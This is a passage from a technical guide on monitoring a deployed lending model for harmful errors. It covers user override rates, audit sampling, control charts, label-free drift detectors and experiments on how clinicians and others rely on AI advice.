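Values of h and f measured on one model may not hold for its replacement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the equivalent problem for language models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, one grader's version of h − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one set of corrections for both models could make the more accurate model appear, with high confidence, to be the less accurate one. A lender that installs a new model should therefore measure its underwriters'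 h and f again before using the formula.

### Auditing accepted and overridden cases

To estimate h and f, the lender must find out whether the model was right in a sample of cases. The sample must include accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because the accepted ones include the errors that underwriters missed.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, set out a method for algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a given condition. Clinicians review the charts of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of those it does not. The analyst then multiplies the counts from the sample by the inverse of the sampling fraction. A lender with 1,250 overrides a week might prefer to sample both groups:

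| | Cases | Audited | Model wrong | Model right | Multiply by | Estimated wrong | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 1,250 | 250 | 60 | 190 | 5 | 300 | 950 |
| Accepted | 8,750 | 875 | 20 | 855 | 10 | 200 | 8,550 |

The estimate of h is 300 / (300 + 200), or 60%, and the estimate of f is 950 / (950 + 8,550), or 10%. The raw counts, without the multipliers, would give 75% for h and 18% for f, because the audit deliberately oversamples overrides. Tang and colleagues call this partial verification bias. In their simulations, weighted estimates were much less biased than unweighted ones.

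The audit measures f to within about 0.6 percentage points but h only to within about 11, because the estimate of missed errors depends on just 20 cases. Auditing more of the accepted recommendations would help most. Tang and colleagues also describe sampling in two rounds, using a pilot round to choose the risk groups where further sampling is likely to be most informative. For the lender, those might be applicants whose scores fall just above or below the cut-off. In the simulations, the second round improved precision when the missed cases clustered in certain groups, but made little difference when the risk scores located them poorly.

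The same audit measures the error rate directly, at 5% plus or minus one point, so the lender does not need the override formula that week. The formula becomes useful in later weeks, when the lender has a new override rate but no new labels. With the audited values of h and f, it would give the error rate to within about 1.6 points if underwriters still behave as they did during the audit. The lender has to repeat the audit periodically to check that they do.

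Auditors should not know which cases underwriters overrode, since that knowledge could sway their verdicts. The verdicts also have to be correct. If the auditor is a second underwriter who makes the same mistakes as the first, the audit measures how often the two agree rather than how often the first was right.

### Telling a real rise from chance

Even if nothing changes, the override rate varies from week to week. A control chart plots the rate with limits three standard deviations above and below its average:

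limits = R ± 3 × √(R(1 − R) / n)

With 10,000 decisions a week and an average override rate of 12.5%, the limits are about 11.5% and 13.5%. Chance alone would take the rate outside them about once in 370 weeks. The limits widen as the number of cases falls. The example in *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a formula sheet from the East London NHS Foundation Trust (ELFT), has an average of 67% and about 95 cases a day, so its limits are roughly 52% and 82%. At a loan office with the same 12.5% average but only 200 applications a week, the override rate could range from 5.5% to 19.5% without triggering an alarm, and a doubling of the model's errors would usually go unnoticed.

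These limits are valid only if decisions are independent and the chance of an override stays the same. Real override rates vary more than they would under those conditions. If half of the lender's underwriters override 5% of recommendations and the other half override 20%, the average is 12.5% when the two halves share the work equally. In a week when the more sceptical half handles 60% of the applications, the rate is 14% and the chart raises an alarm, although neither the model nor any underwriter's behaviour has changed. Setting the limits from the spread of past weekly rates avoids some of these alarms but misses smaller changes.

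Using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the lender needs about 3,000 decisions in each of the two periods it compares, or about two days' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the override rate from 12.5% to 15%. If the error rate rose from 5% to the 6% that the lender tolerates, the override rate would rise by only half a point, to 13%, and the test would need about 70,000 decisions in each period, or seven weeks' worth. If the true override rate were 13%, the weekly rate on the control chart would cross the upper limit in only about 7% of weeks.

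### What to record besides the rate

The same override rate can result from very different behaviour, so the lender should log several facts about each override, beginning with its direction. The model in the previous section recommends approving 9,140 applicants, 320 of whom would default, and declining 860, of whom 180 would repay. If h is 60% and f is 10% for both kinds of recommendation, underwriters decline 1,074 applicants the model recommended approving, and 18% of those overrides correct an error. They approve 176 applicants the model recommended declining, and 61% of those overrides correct an error. The underwriters are equally skilled in both directions, but the percentages differ because 21% of the model's recommendations to decline are wrong, compared with 3.5% of its recommendations to approve.

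Incentives also affect which decisions users override. The FDIC's former model risk guidance warned that users are less likely to challenge an outcome that benefits them. An underwriter who earns a bonus for each loan might accept a risky approval but contest every refusal, so a low override rate among approvals would be weak evidence that those approvals were sound.

When a model's output is a number, the override rate does not measure how much users change it. An underwriter who cuts a $10,000 loan to $9,500 and one who refuses it each add one override to the count. A finer measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a user moves from her first estimate toward the model's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If an underwriter would have lent $6,000, the model proposes $10,000 and she lends $9,000, the weight is 0.75. Calculating it requires a record of the underwriter's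 own figure from before she sees the model's.

The lender can use the recorded reasons to separate faults from ordinary judgement. If the number of underwriters selecting "income figure wrong" jumps from 10 a week to 200, the lender should inspect the income field. Other reasons do not imply an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that hotline staff must consider resources and recent investigations as well as risk, so they may be right to override an accurate score. The lender could exclude overrides made for such reasons from its calculation of f.

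Logging which user made each override helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in staff. If the model gets worse, the override rate should rise for most underwriters who handle similar cases, whereas a nervous new employee affects only her own rate. Users also differ in skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. An average over all users would give overrides by skilled and unskilled users the same weight.

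Breaking the override rate down by subgroup can reveal errors that the overall rate hides. In the earlier example, the model was wrong on 14% of applicants under 25, who made up a tenth of all applicants, and on 4% of the rest. With the usual h and f, underwriters would override 17% of recommendations for the younger group and 12% for everyone else. If the younger group's error rate doubled to 28%, the overall error rate would reach 6.4%, above the lender's tolerance. The overall override rate would rise only to 13.2%, within its control limits, but the younger group's rate would rise to 24%, above that group's upper limit of 20.6%.

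Subgroup records can also reveal prejudice among users. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender's employee who denies a loan that the model would have approved. The employee might have information that the model lacks, or might be prejudiced. If such refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group, the review is harming applicants it was meant to protect, and a higher override rate for that group doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

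Finally, the lender should check whether each override was correct. Overriding a yes-or-no recommendation reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. At this lender, 24% are. The underwriters remove 300 errors and add 950, which raises the total from the model's 500 to 1,150. Counting all errors equally may be unfair to the underwriters, though, because a default usually costs more than a lost customer. Their 1,074 refusals prevent 192 defaults and turn away 882 good payers, which is worthwhile if one default costs more than about 4.6 times the profit on a good loan.

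The FDIC's former guidance told banks to track how overrides perform. It said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, often means the model needs revision. Consistent improvement is stronger evidence than a high rate, which can come entirely from f. The version that the FDIC and two other agencies issued in April 2026 covers user feedback in general but no longer mentions overrides.

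### Refused loans have no outcome

The lack of repayment records for refused applicants is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the decisions being studied determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap in the records of a company that made small loans.

The lender therefore gets outcomes for the 176 overrides that approved a loan and for none of the 1,074 that refused one. Of the 176, 61% correct an error, compared with 24% of all overrides. An analyst who relied on the 176 would conclude that underwriters improve on the model.

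The estimates of e, h and f are also biased. The lender can observe 236 model errors on the 8,242 loans it makes: 128 defaulters whom the model and the underwriter both approved, and 108 good payers whom the model would have declined. From these loans alone, the lender would calculate a model error rate of 2.9% instead of 5%, an h of 46% instead of 60%, and an f of 0.8% instead of 10%. Waiting for more loans to mature would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

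One remedy is to infer the missing outcomes from similar applicants who received loans. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes Begg and Greenes's method for doing this. The method requires that, among cases with the same recorded information, the chance of observing an outcome does not depend on what that outcome would be. An underwriter who refuses someone because of an alarming phone call breaks that condition, because the applicant is riskier than the file suggests. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) concludes that when the decision-maker has information the algorithm lacks, the data generally give only a range of possible values unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

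That range can be very wide. In the lender's case, perhaps all 1,074 refused applicants would have defaulted, or perhaps all would have repaid. The 176 overrides with known outcomes removed 108 errors and added 68. Taken together, the overrides could have removed as many as 1,114 errors a week on balance or added as many as 1,034. (The true figure in this example is 650 added.)

Randomisation can narrow the uncertainty. Approving some refused applicants at random is costly, but Ben-Michael and colleagues instead show the model's recommendation in a random half of cases and hide it in the other half, while a person still makes every decision. The two halves contain about the same number of applicants who would default if given a loan, and about the same number who would repay. If 200 borrowers default in the half with recommendations and 260 in the half without, underwriters who saw the recommendations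 must have refused about 60 more defaulters. If 4,100 borrowers repay in the first half and 4,000 in the second, they must have refused about 100 fewer good payers. The recommendations therefore prevented about 160 errors, although the lender still does not know the total number of errors in either half.

This design assumes that the recommendation affects repayment only through the underwriter's decision, so she must not tell applicants what the model recommended. The design shows whether the model helps underwriters but, unlike an audit, does not determine h or f.

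### Reading both signals together

Data drift and overrides come from different sources, so checking them together can narrow down the likely causes. In the table below, "up" means the override rate has crossed its upper control limit, and "flat" means it is within its limits.

| | Overrides up | Overrides flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | The model is failing on new kinds of input and users notice; a data fault is producing visibly absurd outputs; or users distrust unfamiliar cases that the model handles well | The change is harmless; or the model is failing and users follow it anyway, through automation bias or because they cannot recognise the errors |
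| **No drift** | Concept drift that users can see; a change in staff, rules, incentives or screen design; alert fatigue; or drift in a field that nobody tests | Nothing has changed; or concept drift that users cannot see; or more errors together with less careful checking |

When drift and the override rate both rise, the lender can check whether the extra overrides fall on the inputs that drifted. If the share of applicants under 25 doubles to 20% and underwriters treat each age group as before, the override rate should rise from 12.5% to 13.0% because there are more young applicants. A rate of 14.5% would mean that something had also changed within the age groups. Even a rate of exactly 13.0% would still be a concern, because the same change in mix raises the model's error rate to 6%.

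Timing helps distinguish other causes. A data fault usually begins at a particular hour, often after a software release. If overrides start rising on the day a new approval rule takes effect, the model is probably not the cause. The two signals can also affect each other. If the lender tells its underwriters about every drift alarm, they may become warier and override the model more often, which would look like independent confirmation of a problem that does not exist.

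Input drift with a flat override rate is the hardest combination to interpret, because users who check carefully and find nothing wrong produce the same record as users who have stopped checking. The lender should first audit the recommendations that users accepted for drifted inputs, since any missed errors will be there.

When both signals are flat, neither points to any particular case to audit, and an attacker may have deliberately kept them flat. Routine random audits are then the only protection against hidden errors. They also need far fewer cases than monitoring overrides does, because each label measures error directly. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% with 80% power, the lender needs labels for about 430 randomly chosen decisions in each period, compared with 3,000 decisions if it relies on overrides. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200 labels, compared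 with 70,000 decisions.

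## Benchmark experiments: finding the shifts that cause errors

Random audits measure the error rate directly, but a lender may wait a year for the true answers, or labels. Researchers have therefore designed detectors that need few or no labels and are meant to raise an alarm only when a shift causes errors. They test these detectors on benchmarks, which are public datasets with all the labels, and either introduce a shift or use a known one. The detection rate is the share of shifted batches that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of unchanged batches that do.

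### Detecting any shift

The early experiments by Rabanser and colleagues scored detectors on finding any change, harmful or not. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The researchers removed test images of one class, or altered the images by adding noise, by rotating, moving or enlarging them, or by turning them into adversarial examples, which contain small changes calculated to mislead a classifier. They also varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected. Each detector received between 10 and 10,000 images and ran at a 5% significance level.

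The most successful detector ran a separate KS test on the probabilities that the image classifier assigned to each class, and applied the Bonferroni correction. It had the highest average detection rate at every sample size of 20 images or more. The table compares it with a domain classifier and the best MMD test, which used images compressed by an autoencoder with random weights.

| New images | KS tests on the classifier's outputs | MMD on compressed images | Domain classifier |
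|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run | 67% |

These averages combine easy and hard cases. With 50 images, the winning detector found 70% of the strongest rotations and enlargements. When the researchers removed images of one class, it found only 7% of the changes with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. It rarely found faint noise at any sample size. With 100 images, the detection rate was 64% when all of them had been altered and 25% when one in ten had.

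Failing to detect faint noise may not matter if the classifier still works, and some of the shifts that the tests did detect were harmless. In one experiment, the classifier learned to recognise 100 objects photographed from one side and then received photographs from the other side. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a harmless difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, where the sixes slant differently.

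Rabanser and colleagues checked for harm by labelling only the most unusual images. This gave a good approximation of the classifier's accuracy with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images. For the lender's 10,000 weekly applications, that would mean 10 to 100 labels. However, the most unusual applications may have a higher error rate than the rest, so this approach could exaggerate the harm when only some of the inputs have changed.

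### Disagreement between models

Another way to look for harmful shifts is to check whether models that fit the training data equally well disagree about the new inputs. If they do, the training data don't determine the right answers for those inputs, and there is less reason to trust any one model. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) turned this idea into a detector called Detectron.

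Suppose the lender wants to check 50 new applications. Detectron trains a second model of the same type to give the right answers on the training data and to disagree with the lender's model on the 50 new applications. Each disagreement counts 1/51 as much as a correct answer on a training case, so disagreeing on all 50 counts for less than getting one more training case right. Detectron then trains further models to disagree on the applications where the earlier ones agreed with the lender's model. It records the share of the 50 on which at least one model disagreed, and repeats the procedure with old applications that were not used to train the lender's model.

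The second model can't contradict the first on an ordinary applicant without also getting similar training cases wrong, but it can do so with few such errors when the applicant is unlike any in the training data. A much higher disagreement rate on the new applications therefore triggers an alarm.

Detectron assumes that the relation between inputs and true answers has not changed. Its supporting theorem shows that excess disagreement implies a change in the inputs, but not that the change causes errors, so it proves less than the paper's title suggests. To use Detectron, the lender would have to keep its training data available and train new models for every batch it checks.

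D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoids this retraining. The model's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input. D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from these ranges, measures the share of each set that differs from the model's main predictions, and records the largest share. Before release, it does this for many batches of old inputs. If the lender accepts a 10% false alarm rate, a new batch triggers an alarm when its recorded share exceeds that of 90% of the old batches.

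The D3M paper compared several detectors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The heart disease records come from different hospitals, as do the Camelyon17 microscope images of lymph node tissue. CIFAR-10.1 is a later collection of photographs that its creators tried to make as similar as possible to CIFAR-10. The table gives detection rates for batches of 10 and 50 cases at a 10% significance level.

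| Detector | Heart disease (10 / 50) | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 50) | Camelyon17 (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% |
| Domain classifier | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

The CIFAR-10.1 results are the best evidence for disagreement methods. The two ordinary drift tests raised alarms about as often as they would by chance, while Detectron found 83% of the shifts with 50 images. But the ranking depends on the data. With 50 heart disease records, the simple domain classifier did better than either disagreement method.

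D3M's results also varied widely from run to run. On batches of 50 heart disease records, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs that differed only in their random starting values. A single installation could therefore perform much better or worse than the 69% average. D3M is also sensitive to a setting that controls how varied the alternative predictions are. If this is too high, D3M raises an alarm on every batch, whether or not the data has shifted.

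Disagreement measures doubt rather than error, so D3M can raise a false alarm when the model is right about unfamiliar applicants but other plausible models disagree. It can also miss a mistake that all the plausible models share. Like any test on inputs, it cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The paper also proves that D3M can fail when the original model is poor. Equally good alternatives may then disagree with it so often on old inputs that new inputs cannot raise the rate, and D3M detects harmful shifts hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

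A newer version, called CALD, is designed for tables of data such as loan applications. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduced it for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which read labelled past cases along with the new ones and make predictions without further training. CALD briefly retrains the model's output stage to stay accurate on some labelled old cases while contradicting the model's own predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, so the model does worse on the old cases. Both goals are easier to meet when the new cases are unfamiliar, so the warning sign is an unusually low loss on the old cases.

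If CALD is set to a false alarm rate of α and calibrated on K batches of old data, its actual rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for α = 5% and K = 99. Across 14 datasets, it matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on harmless ones. The false alarm guarantee does not cover these results, because the researchers chose a training setting for each dataset partly by looking at data they knew had shifted. It does cover a fixed configuration they also tested. Their proof that CALD detects harmful shifts applies only to extreme ones, and none of the ten datasets they checked met its conditions. The conflict between the two goals behaved as predicted on nine of the ten, which is encouraging but does not guarantee detection.

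### Tracking the error rate over time

Some detectors test the error rate itself. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses true labels to test the error rate sequentially.

The test first calculates an upper bound on the model's original error rate. If the lender has 10,000 labelled past applications with a 5% error rate, the simplest formula gives a bound of 6.2% with 95% confidence. The lender then adds its tolerance of one percentage point, giving a threshold of 7.2%. As new labels arrive, the test calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since release and raises an alarm if this bound exceeds the threshold. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit that the lender chooses in advance, however often the lender checks.

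The guarantee holds for covariate shift, label shift, concept drift or any mixture of them, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample from each period. Repayment records for approved loans alone would not meet this condition.

Averaging over the whole period since release can delay an alarm. Suppose the model's error rate is 5% for 50 weeks and then doubles to 10%. The average since release rises above 6% only in the 13th week after the change, even if the lender gets every label immediately. The statistical margins delay the alarm further. A lender that needs to catch sudden failures should restart the average from time to time and divide its allowance for false alarms among the restarts.

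In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use a second model, instead of new labels, to estimate how likely the first is to be wrong. They use labelled data from before release to choose a cut-off that separates likely errors from other cases. After release, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm if it rises significantly.

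Suppose the second model marks 10% of past applications as likely errors. The lender's model was wrong on 30% of these and about 2.2% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 5%. If the second model later marks 15% of applications, the estimated error rate is 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 2.2%, or about 6.4%. This is above the lender's 6% tolerance, although the test would need enough cases to rule out chance.

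The estimate is right only if the error rates within the two groups stay the same. If a large employer closes, for example, more applicants in both groups may default while the marked share does not change. The second model can also become less accurate on unfamiliar applicants, for whom the lender needs it most.

### What a few true labels add

Prediction-powered risk monitoring labels most cases with a helper model and uses a few true labels to correct the helper's mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026).

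Suppose the lender has true labels for 500 randomly chosen applications from one week and none for the other 9,500. When checked against the helper's labels, the recommendations have an error rate of 7% on the 9,500 and 6.8% on the 500. The true labels give an error rate of 10% on the 500, so the helper's labels underestimate it by 3.2 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 7% gives a corrected estimate of 10.2% for the week.

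This correction removes the helper's bias on average, however inaccurate the helper is. A poor helper can still make the estimate less precise, so the method gives the helper's labels less weight when they have predicted the true errors poorly. The false alarm guarantee is the same as for the test with true labels alone. It holds for any type of shift and any helper accuracy, as long as the true labels are a random sample from each period.

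How much the helper saves depends on the correlation ρ between the errors that its labels indicate and the true errors. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases, and the best weight for the helper, the formula in the paper implies:

share of variance removed = ρ² × N / (N + n)

With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, a correlation of 0.5 removes 23% of the variance, equivalent to about 30% more labels. A correlation of 0.9 is equivalent to about four times as many labels.

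Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. In an image experiment, they gradually added noise until the average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, while the test that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor published by Schirmer and colleagues in 2025 raised no alarm.

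In another experiment, the monitored language model answered questions from several benchmarks, and the questions became harder from step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The test with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530. With a small language model as the helper, the alarm came at step 509, and with the much stronger GPT-4.1 it came at step 450. GPT-4.1 therefore cut the delay between passing the limit and the alarm by roughly a third, from about 250 steps to 170.

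In most of the experiments, the researchers accepted up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This is a generous limit, and a stricter one would have delayed these alarms. In a separate test on the language model, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

Disagreement methods are not better than Zhang and colleagues' test just because they can raise an alarm after 50 unlabelled inputs, while the test takes hundreds of labelled steps. They detect an abrupt difference between two batches and assume that the true answers follow the same rule as before. Zhang and colleagues' test has to establish that the average error rate has passed a stated limit, and it also works when that rule changes (concept drift). Their comparison did not include Detectron or D3M, so the failure of one label-free monitor does not show that these two would have missed the same shifts.

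A few labels are also more useful the sooner they arrive. A company could ask someone to grade a random sample of chatbot answers the same day. But if the lender's labels take a year, a test that needs 160 more labels after the error rate passes the limit will raise its alarm more than a year late. The lender could use a label-free alarm to decide which applications to investigate sooner, then check the error rate when the true labels arrive.

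### Separating population change from data faults

The methods described so far may detect a harmful shift without identifying its cause. If applicants' recorded incomes fall, the lender may be receiving poorer applicants, or its software may be recording incomes incorrectly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a wrong guess about the cause can distort an estimate of the model's performance.

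The researchers used a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will cancel. In one scenario, subscribers became less active. In a second, a fault recorded zero activity for half of them. A third combined both changes. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. One estimator reweighted old cases to match the new inputs, which assumes that the population has changed. Another matched each new case to similar old cases and reused their labels, which assumes that only the recorded data have changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

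| What changed | Assume no change | Assume the population changed | Assume the recorded data changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity wrongly recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was wrong. When both changes happened together, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the three.

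Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on old data with known labels. Suppose the lender's software logs show that income now arrives as zero for 30% of applicants. The share of self-employed applicants has also risen. An analyst sets income to zero for a random 30% of old applications and gives self-employed applicants more weight, to match their current share. She then runs the model on this altered data and counts its errors. Running it again with the incomes restored shows how much accuracy the lender would gain by fixing the fault.

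In several real datasets, including Lending Club loans, the researchers simulated missing values and changes in how the software calculated some fields. On the loans, their estimates of the model's accuracy were off by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 to 2.8 points for reweighting alone and 6.7 to 8.6 for assuming no change. For the F1 score on the same loans, though, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than their method.

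This method produces an estimate instead of an alarm, so it has no detection rate or false alarm rate. In the main experiments, the researchers gave it the exact list of faults present. When they planted four faults at once and revealed only some of them, the estimates improved with each additional fault revealed. The method also assumes that people who match on the fields used for reweighting behave as they did before.

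The method had mixed results in a simulated 12-week deployment of the cancellation model. In week 6, a fault removed profile data for many users, but fixing it would hardly have improved the predictions. A less obvious error in the payment categories did more damage, and the method correctly ranked it as the more useful one to fix. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance. This drop was present in the data before the researchers added any faults. Its cause is unknown, but it coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate.

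### How planted shifts differ from real ones

The week 8 failure illustrates a general problem with these experiments. Researchers who plant a shift know when it starts, which cases it affects and what the data would have looked like without it, but a lender knows none of this, and its data may be changing in several ways at once.

Ordinary change can also hide a planted shift. In Solozobov's experiment on Lending Club loans, the combined severity score reached its maximum even without a planted shift. When he added increasing amounts of noise to borrowers' incomes, debts and use of credit, the score rose in only one of the ten years he monitored. Some of the underlying measures rose further, but he could attribute this to the noise only because he could compare the same loans with and without it.

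Gradual shifts are also harder to find than the abrupt ones in most benchmarks. When a detector compares a batch from one hospital with a batch from another, every case in the second batch comes from the new source. A lender that slowly gains self-employed customers may at first have only a few in each batch, which is closer to the experiments in which Rabanser and colleagues altered one image in ten. Most of these tests also assume that cases are independent, but applications that arrive close together may resemble each other, for instance because of a local advertising campaign.

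Benchmarks also contain far more harmful shifts than a lender is likely to meet. Suppose the lender tests one batch a week with a detector that has an 83% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and that harmful shifts occur in two weeks a year. Over the year, it can expect about 1.7 correct alarms and five false ones, so about three in four alarms will be false. Harmless shifts could cause more false alarms.

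## Experiments with people: do users override wrong outputs?

A lender can choose how often a detector raises false alarms, but it has to measure how its underwriters react to the model's outputs. The two rates it needs are h, the share of wrong outputs that users override, and f, the share of right outputs they override. Experiments can measure both because the researchers, who often plant the errors themselves, know which outputs are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so the over-reliance rate is 1 − h and the under-reliance rate is f.

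### Clinicians using language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

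The trial measured accuracy instead of overrides, but the averages allow a rough estimate. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians who received errors got about 62% of the altered cases right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these physicians may never have seen the errors.

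In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected a language model's recommendations for 21 short cases. The recommendation was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. Participants rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations (h) and 16.5% of the right ones (f). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true h could be as low as 46%, or the true f as low as 10%. On a seven-point trust scale, participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than the right ones, yet they accepted half of them. Trust ratings could therefore reveal some doubts that an override rate misses.

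*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment with an AI's own errors rather than planted ones. Thirteen family physicians from the Madrid health service spoke with simulated patients while a commercial assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. (One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.) The cases were deliberately difficult, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations. The physician's first diagnosis differed from the suggestion in 22 of those 51 consultations (h = 43%) and in 16 of the 89 where the suggestion was right (f = 18%).

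In another 120 consultations, the assistant made suggestions that the physicians could not see. Their first diagnosis differed from 60% of the wrong suggestions and 36% of the right ones. Showing the suggestions lowered both rates by about 17 percentage points, so the gap between them barely changed (24 points when hidden, 25 when shown). The samples are small, and the drop for wrong suggestions could be due to chance. But the result suggests that overrides can carry information about errors even if users don't scrutinise the output, because their own judgement is more likely to differ from a wrong answer than from a right one.

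*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these medical studies. In it, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the rest received GPT-4's uncorrected answer in one of three formats. When GPT-4 explained its diagnosis step by step, it was wrong in 20% of cases. The radiologists overrode 70% of these wrong diagnoses and 6–9% of the right ones, depending on whether the explanation was also right.

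### Mammograms, used cars and quiz questions

In a 2023 study of automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time, so f was about 20%. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct 20% of the time and very experienced readers 46%.

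The last two figures are minimums for h, because a reader may have rejected the wrong suggestion but chosen another wrong rating. For the inexperienced readers, h may have been no higher than f, in which case their overrides were not a sign of errors. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study that also used mammograms, found a similarly small gap. Radiologists were wrong 22% of the time after a correct suggestion and correct 28% of the time after a wrong one.

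Two experiments outside medicine also measured how often people override wrong and right advice. In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people each judged the prices of 16 cars, with advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Participants who saw the model's two leading answers rejected its suggestion 39% of the time when it was wrong and 23% when it was right.

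The last column of the table shows how much these differences matter for monitoring. If the lender's underwriters behaved like the participants, the lender would need this many decisions in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the model's error rate from 5% to 10%. With the h of 60% and f of 10% in the lender example, it needs about 3,000 per period.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | h | f | Decisions needed per period |
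|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step explanations | 20% | 70% | 6–9% | 1,500–2,000 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | 50% | 16.5% | 8,600 |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 36% | 43% | 18% | 16,000 |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* | 62% | 39% | 23% | 45,000 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 25% | 39% | 28% | 105,000 |

At 10,000 decisions a week, the lender would need less than two days of data in each period if its underwriters behaved like the radiologists, and more than ten weeks if they behaved like the people judging used cars.

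Some studies report rates that don't fit the override formula, which needs rates for all outputs, including those the user already agreed with. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a common method that counts acceptance only when the person's first answer differed from the AI's, to isolate the effect of the advice.

Other experiments found signs of algorithm aversion. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, trace the term to work including a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. They prefer "algorithm discretion", because people may also rely on algorithms too much or reject them for good reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the oesophagus, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*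 (2026) missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right.

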